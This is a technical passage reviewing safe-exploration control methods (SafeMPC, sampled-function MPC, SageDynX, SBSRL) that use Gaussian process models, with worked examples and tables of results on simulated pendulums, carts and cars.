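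A boat is exploring upstream of a weir. Its engine can hold it against a current of up to 3 m/s, and the current rises by 0.5 m/s every 5 metres towards the weir. The operator does not know this rate and assumes a rise of at most 1 m/s over that distance. After measuring 2 m/s, the boat can advance 5 metres, because the current there cannot exceed 3 m/s. It then measures 2.5 m/s and has to stop, because the current at the next point could be 3.5 m/s. The current there is actually 3 m/s, which is still safe, but the operator cannot learn this from measurements behind the boat.

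In simulations, Yang and colleagues had no safety violations. They reached 96 per cent of the true feasible zone for a vehicle avoiding an obstacle, but only 52 per cent for a pendulum. The pendulum's exploration may have stopped before reaching a true equilibrium, because finding the most accurate model exactly is NP-hard and their program uses an approximation that can stop early.

On a third task, in which a force moves a mass along a line, the result depended heavily on the assumed Lipschitz constant, whose correct value was 1.73.

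| Assumed Lipschitz constant | Rounds | Share of the feasible zone reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

The drop is abrupt partly because the states lie on a grid of whole numbers. No two grid points are between 1.42 and 2 apart, so for adjacent pairs a constant of 1.9 rules out the same next states as 1.73, while a constant of 2 rules out fewer. Even so, if an engineer overestimated the constant by 16 per cent, the rover would explore almost nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the search makes reasonable progress, but never below the true value. An engineer who does not know the true value cannot tell from the search's progress when to stop lowering the constant.

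## A pendulum controller that always keeps an escape plan

The recovery-region method of Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues collects data only inside a region from which a fixed controller can bring the system back to rest. SafeMPC lets the system leave such a region as long as it always has a plan for getting back. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) introduced SafeMPC, and *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) extended it to controllers that learn a task.

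Like the race-car controller, SafeMPC combines a known physical model with a GP that learns the model's error. It also needs a small safe region and a backup controller that keeps the system there. For a car, the backup could be a simple controller that holds the middle of the lane at low speed. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that such a region is hard to find for most systems, and suggest that methods for learning recovery regions could find one.

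### Enclosing the next state

The race-car controller describes each predicted state by a normal distribution, which gives every position some probability. SafeMPC uses an ellipsoid instead, and the true state must lie inside it whenever the GP's confidence band is right. An ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q contains every state x for which

(x − p)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (x − p) ≤ 1

The first ellipsoid is a single point, because the controller knows the current state. To find the next one for a given action, the program takes four steps:

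1. It moves the centre to the known model's prediction plus the GP's mean correction.
2. It stretches the ellipsoid by the known model's slope A at the centre, which changes the shape matrix to AQAᵀ.
3. It computes a box that covers the errors in the first two steps.
4. It encloses the box in a second ellipsoid, then encloses the sum of the two ellipsoids in a single larger one.

The half-width of the box in each direction is

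β s + L r + ½ C r²

Here s is the GP's standard deviation at the centre of the current ellipsoid, and r is the distance from the centre to the ellipsoid's farthest point. L is a Lipschitz constant for the unknown error, so L r allows for the error changing away from the centre. C limits how fast the known model's slope can change, so the last term allows for the model's curvature.

Both papers misprint the formula for enclosing the box, using the half-widths instead of their squares. In n dimensions, the correct shape matrix has n times the squared half-widths on its diagonal.

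The program then repeats the four steps with the new ellipsoid as the starting point. A limit of the form aᵀx ≤ b holds for the whole ellipsoid if

aᵀp + √(aᵀQa) ≤ b

This has the same form as the chance constraint in cautious MPC, but the margin is now the ellipsoid's full half-width in the direction of the limit. If the band is right at all times, no state along the way can break the limit, so the stated probability covers the system's whole operation, not each step separately.

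With one state variable, the ellipsoid is an interval. Suppose the known model has no curvature and multiplies any deviation by 0.9 per step, L is 0.3, and β is 2. Each step then multiplies the interval's half-width by 1.2 and adds 2s.

| Steps ahead | Half-width if s = 0.05 | Half-width if s = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

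SafeMPC requires the last interval to fit inside the safe region. If this region extends 0.5 to either side of the resting point and s is 0.05, four-step plans are impossible because the last interval would be wider than the region. Once more data have reduced s to 0.02, plans of up to six steps are possible.

To slow this growth, SafeMPC plans with feedback, as cautious MPC can. Each step of a plan is then a rule instead of a fixed action. The engineer sets the feedback gain in advance because optimising it as well proved difficult.

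### Why an action is always available

The variance ceiling in the pH study could leave the controller with no permitted action. SafeMPC avoids this problem by keeping its last complete plan. The table shows an example with four-step plans, where a₀ to a₃ are the rules in one plan and b₀ to b₃ are the rules in the next.

| Time | New plan found? | Rule applied | What remains in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
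| 0 | Yes, a₀ to a₃ | a₀ | a₁, a₂, a₃, then backup |
| 1 | No | a₁ | a₂, a₃, then backup |
| 2 | Yes, b₀ to b₃ | b₀ | b₁, b₂, b₃, then backup |
| 3 | No | b₁ | b₂, b₃, then backup |

The safety proof follows the same pattern. The system starts in the safe region, so it can use the backup controller if the program finds no plan. When the program does find a plan, every ellipsoid in it meets the limits and the last one lies in the safe region, so the controller can carry out the plan safely and then switch to the backup. If the program finds no new plan at the next step, the controller can follow the rest of the old one to the safe region. The same argument applies at every later step.

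The old plan remains safe even after new measurements change the GP. Its ellipsoids contained the true path when the program computed them, and the machine has not changed since. The controller therefore doesn't have to check the old plan against the new model.

The reason the program failed to find a new plan also doesn't matter. There may be none, or the optimiser may have missed one. If the optimiser ran out of time, as the race car's sometimes did, the controller could still apply the next rule of its old plan.

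The fallback guarantees safety but not progress. Koller and colleagues could not prove that a new plan will exist at every step, so the system might spend a long time under the backup controller. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) lists this lack of recursive feasibility among the method's weaknesses.

The proof also assumes that no random disturbances act on the system and that the controller knows its exact state. If measurements of the state are noisy, planning can start from an ellipsoid around the measured state instead of a point, but all later ellipsoids are then larger. The 2018 proof required the backup controller to keep the system inside the safe region. Koller and colleagues later allowed the backup controller to take the system outside this region, as long as the system never breaks the actual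 limits.

### Exploring with a way back

As on the engine test benches, SafeMPC explores by maximising the model's predictive uncertainty. It chooses the state and action with the highest predictive standard deviation, summed over the components of the state, but only from those for which it has a complete plan back to the safe region. The ellipsoids determine which states and actions qualify.

Koller and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum like the one in the recovery-region study, with a similarly inaccurate linear model. The GP started with 25 measurements from inside the safe region. The controller had no explicit limits on angle or speed, so only the requirement to return to the safe region kept the pendulum from falling.

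In one experiment, the program could reset the pendulum to any state before each of 300 measurements, as long as a safe return from there was possible. The researchers tested horizons of one to five steps and compared how much the measurements reduced the GP's uncertainty about the model error.

With a horizon of one step, the pendulum could go only one step outside the safe region. Its measurements stayed close to the upright position, and the information gained soon levelled off. A horizon of four steps gave the best result and covered a much larger area. At five steps, the final ellipsoid was often too large to fit inside the safe region, as in the interval example, so exploration was slow at first.

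Longer horizons became more useful as the model improved. In a second experiment, without resets, the controller had collected similar amounts of information with horizons of three and four steps after 50 measurements, but four was clearly better after 200. Koller and colleagues suggest starting with a short horizon and lengthening it when information gain levels off.

These results measure information, not how often the pendulum fell. They also do not test the theorem, because β was fixed at 2, which does not guarantee a valid confidence band. The safe region was a cautious approximation of the true region of attraction, which can be computed only from the true dynamics, and an engineer with a real machine would not know those.

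### Two plans with the same first action

A plan for getting back to safety is usually too short to be a good plan for the task. A racing driver can plan an emergency stop over a short distance, but has to look further ahead to choose the best line through a corner. SafeMPC can therefore make two plans at once, both beginning with the same action. The safety plan uses ellipsoids and must end in the safe region, while the performance plan is longer and uses an ordinary approximate prediction.

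A simpler design, which chooses the best action for the task and then replaces it with the closest safe one, can get stuck. In an example from Koller and colleagues, a system at position 0 can move one place left, stay or move one place right. Position −1 has the best score but is unsafe, position 1 has the second-best score, and all other positions score nothing. The best action for the task is to move left, and the closest safe action is to stay, so the system remains at 0 forever. Planning for safety and performance together makes it move right.

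The pendulum test without resets used a five-step performance plan chosen for high variance along its path. This plan increased the information collected for every safety horizon except the one-step horizon.

### Failures on the cart and pole

The 2019 study also tested SafeMPC on a simulated cart that had to carry an upright pole from position −2 to position 2.6. The rail ended at 3.0, so the cart could overshoot by at most 0.4, and the pole was not allowed to fall to the floor. The GP had no data at the start. Each run lasted 50 steps, and the model was updated only between runs. Six repetitions of eight runs each gave 48 runs in total.

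To encourage exploration, the performance plan minimised a cost that levels off, like PILCO's. The comparison controller used the same cost with chance constraints like those in cautious MPC, but had no safety plan or backup. SafeMPC used a two-step safety plan. The failure counts below are calculated from the published percentages. The costs are for the last run of each repetition, excluding failed runs.

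| Length of performance plan | Chance constraints: failures in 48 runs | Chance constraints: final cost | SafeMPC: failures in 48 runs | SafeMPC: final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 42 | 282 | 0 | over 1,000 |
| 10 steps | 5 | 164 | 0 | 661 |
| 15 steps | 9 | 153 | 0 | 163 |

With 15 steps, SafeMPC avoided all failures at a cost only about 7 per cent higher. With five steps, it may have been safe mainly because it achieved so little. The cost is the sum of squared distances from the target, and a cart that never moved would score about 1,080. (The printed formula also multiplies the sum by 0.1, but the cart that never moved would then score 108, better than every controller in the table.)

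Koller and colleagues say the comparison controller failed with five-step plans because it did not predict far enough ahead to detect that an action would lead to a crash. With 15 steps, they say, it often seemed unable to find a permitted plan and had no backup plan. The backup plan may therefore account for much of SafeMPC's advantage at 15 steps. An engineer could add a backup controller to cautious MPC without using ellipsoids, but the experiment did not test that combination.

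The comparison also gave SafeMPC an advantage, because its backup controller was designed from a linear approximation of the true system. Even with no failures in 48 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

The cost fell fairly steadily from run to run when the safety plan had one or two steps, but it fluctuated more with three or four. The researchers suspect that longer safety plans allowed more aggressive moves, so the controller had to fall back more often. When they removed the performance plan, the controller found no reasonable way to do the task.

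### How far the ellipsoids overstate the uncertainty

The smallest ellipsoid that encloses a box has 1.57 times the box's area in two dimensions and 4.9 times its volume in four, the number of dimensions needed for the cart and pole. SafeMPC adds this excess at every step and carries it into the next ellipsoid.

*Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (2020) tested the ellipsoids over ten steps on a learned model of a mass moving in a plane, which also has four state variables. They were too conservative at longer horizons, even with the system's true Lipschitz constant. The paper attributes this to enclosing boxes in ellipsoids, approximating the sum of ellipsoids, and ignoring how errors at different times are related. The uncertainty in that test was in the starting state, not in a GP, so the test shows how the ellipsoids grow but not how large they would be for a particular GP. The paper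 does say that the method works well for short horizons and systems with few dimensions.

The box also allows the unknown error to take its worst value at each step separately, as if the machine could change between steps. Prajapat and colleagues say the resulting caution may be prohibitive, and plan against sampled models instead. Cautious MPC also treats the steps separately, but it understates the uncertainty because it adds variances, which treats the errors as independent and lets them partly cancel. SafeMPC adds half-widths, so errors never cancel.

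The 2019 paper reduces the excess by using the slope of the GP's mean. In the interval example, suppose the GP has learned that the model error has a slope of −0.3. The true system then multiplies a deviation by about 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 per step. The original method uses only a bound of 0.3 on the size of the slope, so it multiplies by 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. The 2019 method multiplies by 0.6 and adds terms for the curvature of the mean and for changes in the standard deviation. If those terms raise the multiplier to 0.7 and s is 0.05, the half-width after five steps is 0.28 instead of 0.74.

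This version also needs Lipschitz constants only for functions the program can compute, such as the GP's mean and standard deviation, whereas the original method needs one for the unknown error itself.

The basic construction is still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) propagates ellipsoids in a similar way, but with a neural-network model instead of a GP, as part of a safety filter that corrects another controller's unsafe actions.

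### Replacing the GP with a fixed set of waves

SafeMPC also becomes slower as it learns, because a GP's computations grow with the number of measurements. The 2019 study kept only the most informative training points, up to 150. The race-car controller summarised its data with inducing points, but SafeMPC's proof requires an error bound that holds at every input, and none is known for this approximation.

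*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) offers an approximation that does have such a bound. It replaces the kernel with M fixed functions, called features, which are a constant and pairs of cosine and sine waves with frequencies on an evenly spaced grid. The predicted function is a weighted sum of these features, and the data determine the M weights. High frequencies contribute little to a squared-exponential kernel, so the program can leave out waves above a cut-off frequency.

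The work then depends mainly on the number of features instead of the number of measurements N.

| Computation | Full GP grows with | Feature version grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating one choice of kernel settings | N³ | M³ |
| Adding a measurement | N² | M² |
| Predicting the mean at one input | N | M |

For example, with 10,000 measurements and 500 features, adding a measurement takes about 400 times less work.

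The new error bound is

|g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ e(z) + β s(z)

where g is the unknown model error, z is a state and action, and μ and s are the approximate model's mean and standard deviation. The term e(z) is the part of g that the omitted waves would have described. It also makes β slightly larger, because it affects the measured values. For the squared-exponential kernel, the program can compute an upper limit on e(z) from the usual bound on the function's RKHS norm. It then keeps as many waves as it needs to bring this limit below a chosen target. With enough waves, the bound becomes practically the same as the full GP's.

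The bound assumes that g repeats beyond the range of interest, as any sum of these waves does. Jagdt and colleagues reduce the resulting error by making the waves repeat over a distance longer than that range. Their estimate of the remaining error contains the factor exp(−m²/2ℓ²), where m is the extra distance and ℓ is the length scale. This factor is 0.01 when m = 3ℓ, but 0.61 when m = ℓ. In their tests, m was a fifth of the range, which is enough only if ℓ is much shorter than m. The bound does not include this error.

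They ran SafeMPC with both models on a simulated pendulum. Unlike the earlier experiments, these runs used the theoretical formula for β with an assumed norm of 20, so β was at least 20, ten times the value Koller and colleagues had used. The known model had almost the right mass and there was no friction, so the GP mostly had to learn the error from treating the pendulum's motion as linear.

In the exploration test, the controller planned four steps ahead without resets, and each model was trained once on data from the safe region and held fixed. Over 50 repetitions, the controller explored similar areas and collected similar amounts of information with either model, regardless of the size of the initial data set. In the trajectories shown, it stayed within the limits with both models.

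A separate test measured computing time over 100 repetitions, with resets and two-step plans. The time per plan grew with the amount of data for the full GP but hardly changed for the feature version, which was faster with large data sets. The feature version's time varied more between repetitions because the number of waves needed to meet the error target depended on the fitted kernel settings.

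The safety guarantee for the whole system is only 90 per cent, although each band has a 95 per cent confidence level, because the pendulum's state has two components, each with its own model and a 5 per cent risk that its band is wrong. The guarantee also relies on a norm bound that came from noise-free samples of the model error, which are available in a simulation but not from a real machine.

The number of features can grow quickly with the number of inputs. The pendulum has three inputs (angle, speed and torque), so keeping all frequencies within five grid steps of zero requires about 500 features. With five inputs, as for the cart and pole or the race car's correction, the same cut-off requires about 16,000. The full GP would then take less computation unless the controller had more measurements than features.

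## Planning against many sampled models at once

SafeMPC's ellipsoids grow quickly, partly because their calculation allows the unknown part of the machine's behavior to change between steps. A planner can avoid this by sampling many complete functions from the GP, each describing one way the machine might behave. It simulates the same plan under every function and accepts the plan only if all the trajectories meet the limits.

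### One function for the whole plan

Suppose each unit of push moves a cart the same distance, a, and a GP estimates that a is about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows where the cart could be after two steps, within two standard deviations, under three ways of treating the uncertainty in a.

| Plan | Same a at both steps | Fresh random a at each step | Worst a at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
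| Push right twice | 1.60 to 2.40 | 1.72 to 2.28 | 1.60 to 2.40 |
| Push right, then left | exactly 0 | −0.28 to 0.28 | −0.40 to 0.40 |

Only the column that uses the same a at every step describes the real cart. When the pushes add up, drawing a fresh error at each step understates the uncertainty, because a strong push can then follow a weak one. If there is a wall at 2.3, the cart has a 6.7 per cent chance of hitting it, but the fresh-error calculation gives 1.7 per cent. When the pushes cancel, both the fresh-error and the worst-case calculations overstate the uncertainty.

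A sampled function must therefore give the same value whenever a trajectory returns to the same input. A program cannot draw infinitely many values in advance, so it draws them as needed, as in the bioprocess study's back-off calculations. But that study ran its simulations before operation began.

### Sampling inside the optimiser

Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues (2024), in *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC*, sample functions while the controller is running. All the functions share one sequence of actions, but each has its own predicted trajectory. The optimiser starts with a guess of the actions and trajectories, solves a simpler problem near that guess, and repeats this from the improved guess. Each round has three steps:

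1. For each function, draw its value and slope at every state and action in the current guess. The draw takes into account the real measurements and everything already drawn for that function.
2. Discard any function that leaves the GP's confidence band.
3. Solve the simpler problem, which replaces each function with a straight-line approximation, and update the guess.

When the guess stops changing, each trajectory is an exact simulation of one sampled function. Because the guess contains a state for every future step, a graphics processor can sample the function values for all steps at once, whereas an ordinary simulation has to sample them one after another.

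The safety theorem in this study covers an idealised problem in which the plan must be safe for every function in the confidence band and must end in a region where a fixed action keeps the system safe. No program can check infinitely many functions, so the practical version checks a finite sample. For this version, Prajapat and colleagues prove only that some sample comes as close as desired to the true function, at any finite set of inputs, as the number of samples goes to infinity. Their tests used 20 functions, a confidence band of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean, and no final safe region, so the safety theorem does not apply to them.

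In a comparison on a simulated pendulum, three methods predicted the states reached over 31 steps under the same actions. The reference was a simulation of 200,000 sampled functions. The Gaussian margins of cautious MPC covered much too small a region, and SafeMPC's ellipsoids covered far too large a one. The region spanned by 20 sampled trajectories was close to the reference.

The remaining error makes plans look safer than they are, because 20 trajectories rarely include the most extreme ones. If the true pendulum were one more random draw from the GP, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of going further in a given direction than all 20 samples at a given step. This figure holds only if the plan is chosen without looking at the samples. The planner chooses a plan that suits these 20 functions, so the real risk can be higher because of the optimizer's curse.

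In a second test, a simulated car overtook other vehicles without breaking its limits. Planning took the following average times:

| Sampled functions | One optimiser round | Two optimiser rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 ms | 43 ms |
| 20 | 32 ms | 64 ms |
| 80 | 111 ms | 235 ms |

The car's time step was 60 milliseconds. With 20 functions, one round fits easily within that time, but the two rounds used in the overtaking test take slightly too long.

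### A bound that needs no samples

In *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes*, Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues calculate, for each step, an interval that contains the GP's trajectory with at least a chosen probability. To find the next interval, they bound how far the GP function could take the system from any state in the current one. They also add the probability that the trajectory has already left an earlier interval.

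They compared these intervals with the usual method, which replaces each predicted distribution with a normal one. In their test system, states between −1 and 1 move towards zero and all other states stay where they are. If the starting state has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.6, about 20 per cent of trajectories start outside that range and stay there. The normal approximation still shrank almost to nothing, while the new intervals remained wide enough. The new intervals also matched a sample of 100 trajectories.

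This bound needs no minimum number of samples, but it assumes that the true system is a random draw from the GP. It also draws a new enclosure around the possible states at every step, so it would not account for the cart's two opposite pushes cancelling. Polymenakos and colleagues propose it as a final check on a finished policy, such as one from a safety-conscious version of PILCO, before the policy runs on a machine.

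### How many samples are enough

In their later work on finite-sample reachability, Prajapat and colleagues calculate how many functions to draw so that at least one is almost certainly within ε of the true function at every input. They treat the true function as fixed, with a known bound on its RKHS norm.

If one sample is that close and there is no noise, the true state after k steps is within

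ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

of the state predicted by that sample, where L is a Lipschitz constant for the true dynamics. Nobody knows which sample is the close one, so the planner keeps this margin around all of them. The margin still grows with the horizon, but it starts from ε instead of the GP's full uncertainty.

The required number of samples is

N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − p), with p = exp(−C − φ(ε))

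Here δ is the accepted probability of failure, and p is a lower bound on the chance that a single sample is close enough. exp(−φ(ε)) is the probability that a function drawn from the GP prior stays between −ε and ε everywhere. C grows with the squared norm of the difference between the true function and the GP's mean, so p is tiny if the GP predicts the function poorly. If δ is 0.1 per cent, you need 73 samples when p is 10 per cent and 7.6 million when p is one in a million.

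Prajapat and colleagues needed only 70 samples for a simulated pendulum with a 99.9 per cent safety requirement and an ε of 0.002. The GP had 36 evenly spaced measurements with almost no noise, so roughly one sampled function in ten was close enough. They estimated this probability by counting how many sampled functions stayed near the GP's mean, so the figure of 70 is partly an estimate. The pendulum reached its upright position within all limits. Each planning round took about 105 milliseconds, seven times the pendulum's time step, which is acceptable only in a simulation.

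For a simulated car changing lanes, they used 200, 20,000 and 20 million functions. The predicted region shrank as the number of functions rose, and with enough of them it fitted inside the track for all 51 steps. SafeMPC's ellipsoids were already extremely large after 14 steps.

The new controller also ensures that a permitted plan exists at every step, which SafeMPC could not do. After each action, it re-simulates the rest of the old plan from the measured state and discards any sampled function whose predictions have shifted by more than noise and an error of ε could explain. This never removes the sample close to the true function, and the rest of the old plan remains permitted under all the remaining functions. If there are enough samples and the final region is safe under all of them, the safety guarantee holds with the stated probability for the controller's whole operation.

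### Exploring only as far as the task needs

A robot can improve its model while it works, but learning how it behaves in every condition would waste time. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) presents SageDynX, a method that stops exploring when further data could improve the task result only slightly.

SageDynX uses two sets of plans. A pessimistic plan meets all limits and ends in a known safe region under every function in the GP's confidence band. An optimistic plan meets the same conditions, with a margin of ε, under at least one function in the band. The robot carries out only pessimistic plans and uses the optimistic ones to calculate how much it might still gain by learning more.

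Suppose the best optimistic plan for a race car could earn a reward of 100, the best pessimistic plan is certain to earn at least 80, and the engineer accepts a gap of 5. The gap is 20, so the car has to keep exploring. If new data change the figures to 94 and 90, the gap falls to 4 and the car can stop, even if it has never learned how its tyres behave at speeds that no promising plan uses.

To explore, the robot chooses a pessimistic plan that would pass through a poorly known state under at least one plausible function. Because its model is uncertain, the robot may not reach that state. If it doesn't, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, and the measurements from there are informative too. The robot then plans again from wherever it is. Like SafeMPC, it always keeps a way back to the safe region, but it doesn't have to return there between experiments.

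Prajapat and colleagues prove that the final policy is nearly as good as the best policy that meets three conditions. Such a policy must keep a margin of ε from every limit, return to the safe region by the end of a fixed horizon, and be reachable from a known safe starting point through a continuous series of safe policies. SafeOpt's theorem also requires a safe path from a known safe starting point. The final policy's expected reward over roughly that horizon is within Kε of the best such policy's, where K is a constant greater than 10. Noise limits how small ε can be.

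The theorem assumes that the robot already knows its dynamics accurately inside the safe region. It also bounds the exploration time, but the bound can be very large. With a squared-exponential kernel and n state variables, the number of measurements needed grows at most like (1/ε²)(log 1/ε)^(2n). No method can guarantee a near-optimal result in every case with growth slower than (1/ε²)(log 1/ε)^(n/2). For six state variables and an ε of 0.01, the two expressions differ by a factor of nearly a million, so it is unclear how close SageDynX is to the best possible method.

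In simulation, a drone followed a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances, and a race car followed a reference path. Compared with a controller that knew the true dynamics, SageDynX's total deviation was about a tenth that of two alternatives. One alternative did not learn. The other explored for a fixed period (500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car) before starting the task, so part of its disadvantage comes from the length chosen for that period.

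The program checks each plan against a finite set of sampled functions, but the theorem requires the plan to be safe under every plausible function. The safety guarantee applies to the program's plans only if the number of samples and the margins satisfy the finite-sample formula.

### Reinforcement learning with 30 samples

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to reinforcement learning, which improves a policy through repeated trials. Their method, SBSRL, draws a set of functions from the GP prior and keeps them throughout learning. As new data narrow the confidence band, SBSRL clips the functions to fit inside it. Before each trial, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose expected total cost stays below a limit, by a margin, under every sampled function.

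SBSRL also requires the predicted standard deviations along the trajectory to add up to at least a chosen amount. If the best policy for the task already meets this requirement, nothing changes. Otherwise, the program must choose a more informative policy. Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet the requirement.

This is a weaker form of safety than the MPC methods offer, because it limits only the average cost over many trials. With a limit of 10, a policy with a cost of 0 in nine trials out of ten and 90 in the other would be acceptable, since its average cost is 9.

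SBSRL's lemma on the number of samples M is an adaptation of the finite-sample formula:

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(½B² + φ(ζ))))

Here n is the number of state variables, B is the bound on the RKHS norm, and ζ is the required closeness, which plays the role of ε. The safety proof also needs a very small ζ, because errors can build up over a trial. Suppose a trial has 50 steps with a cost of at most 1 each, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and there are two state variables. If the starting policy is known to stay at least 5 below the cost limit, ζ must be less than 0.00014.

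With a prior standard deviation of 1, a sampled function has only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being that close to zero at any single input. The table uses this probability in place of exp(−φ(ζ)) and sets δ to 1 per cent. The lemma requires closeness at every input, so its actual numbers are larger than those in the table.

| Norm bound B | Samples required, at least | Samples used in the GP experiments |
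|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 billion | 30 |
| 3 | about 3 trillion | 30 |
| 10 | about 10⁵² | 30 |

Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples can be large but report that far fewer were enough in practice. The lemma's number is sufficient but not necessary, so a search with 30 samples may well be safe. Drawing functions from a GP that already has good data can also greatly reduce this number, as the pendulum with 70 samples shows.

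In their main GP experiments, the program also departed from the theory by drawing a fresh error at every step instead of using consistent functions, and by penalizing limit violations instead of ruling them out. The safety theorem therefore doesn't cover these runs, and the evidence for their safety is experimental.

In simulations of swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within its cost limits throughout training and earned nearly the best possible reward. A version that checked only the GP's mean prediction broke the limits on both tasks. A separate test compared ways of sampling, each with 30 samples and five repetitions:

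| Sampling method | Pendulum: final reward | Cart and pole: final reward | Cart and pole: worst excess cost, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions drawn once and kept | −190.3 | −274.8 | 0 |
| Functions redrawn before each trial | −195.6 | −275.1 | 0.025 |
| Fresh error at every step | −185.5 | −274.8 | 0 |

The pendulum never broke its limit. The published average and spread for the cart and pole imply that the excess cost came from one of the five repetitions. On these tasks, consistent functions had no visible advantage over fresh errors. But five repetitions are too few to detect a small difference in risk, and neither task was designed to make errors add up in one direction.

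A GP becomes too slow for tasks with many inputs, so Vignola and colleagues also built a version that replaces the sampled functions with five neural networks. None of the GP theorems apply to this version. They tested it on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres to reach a goal. Training began with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but suboptimal policy, followed by 75 trials in each of three repetitions. The car's reward improved, and the average energy it lost in collisions stayed within the limit, which allowed light contact with the tyres. The car lost more energy in collisions with a version that used only the average prediction.
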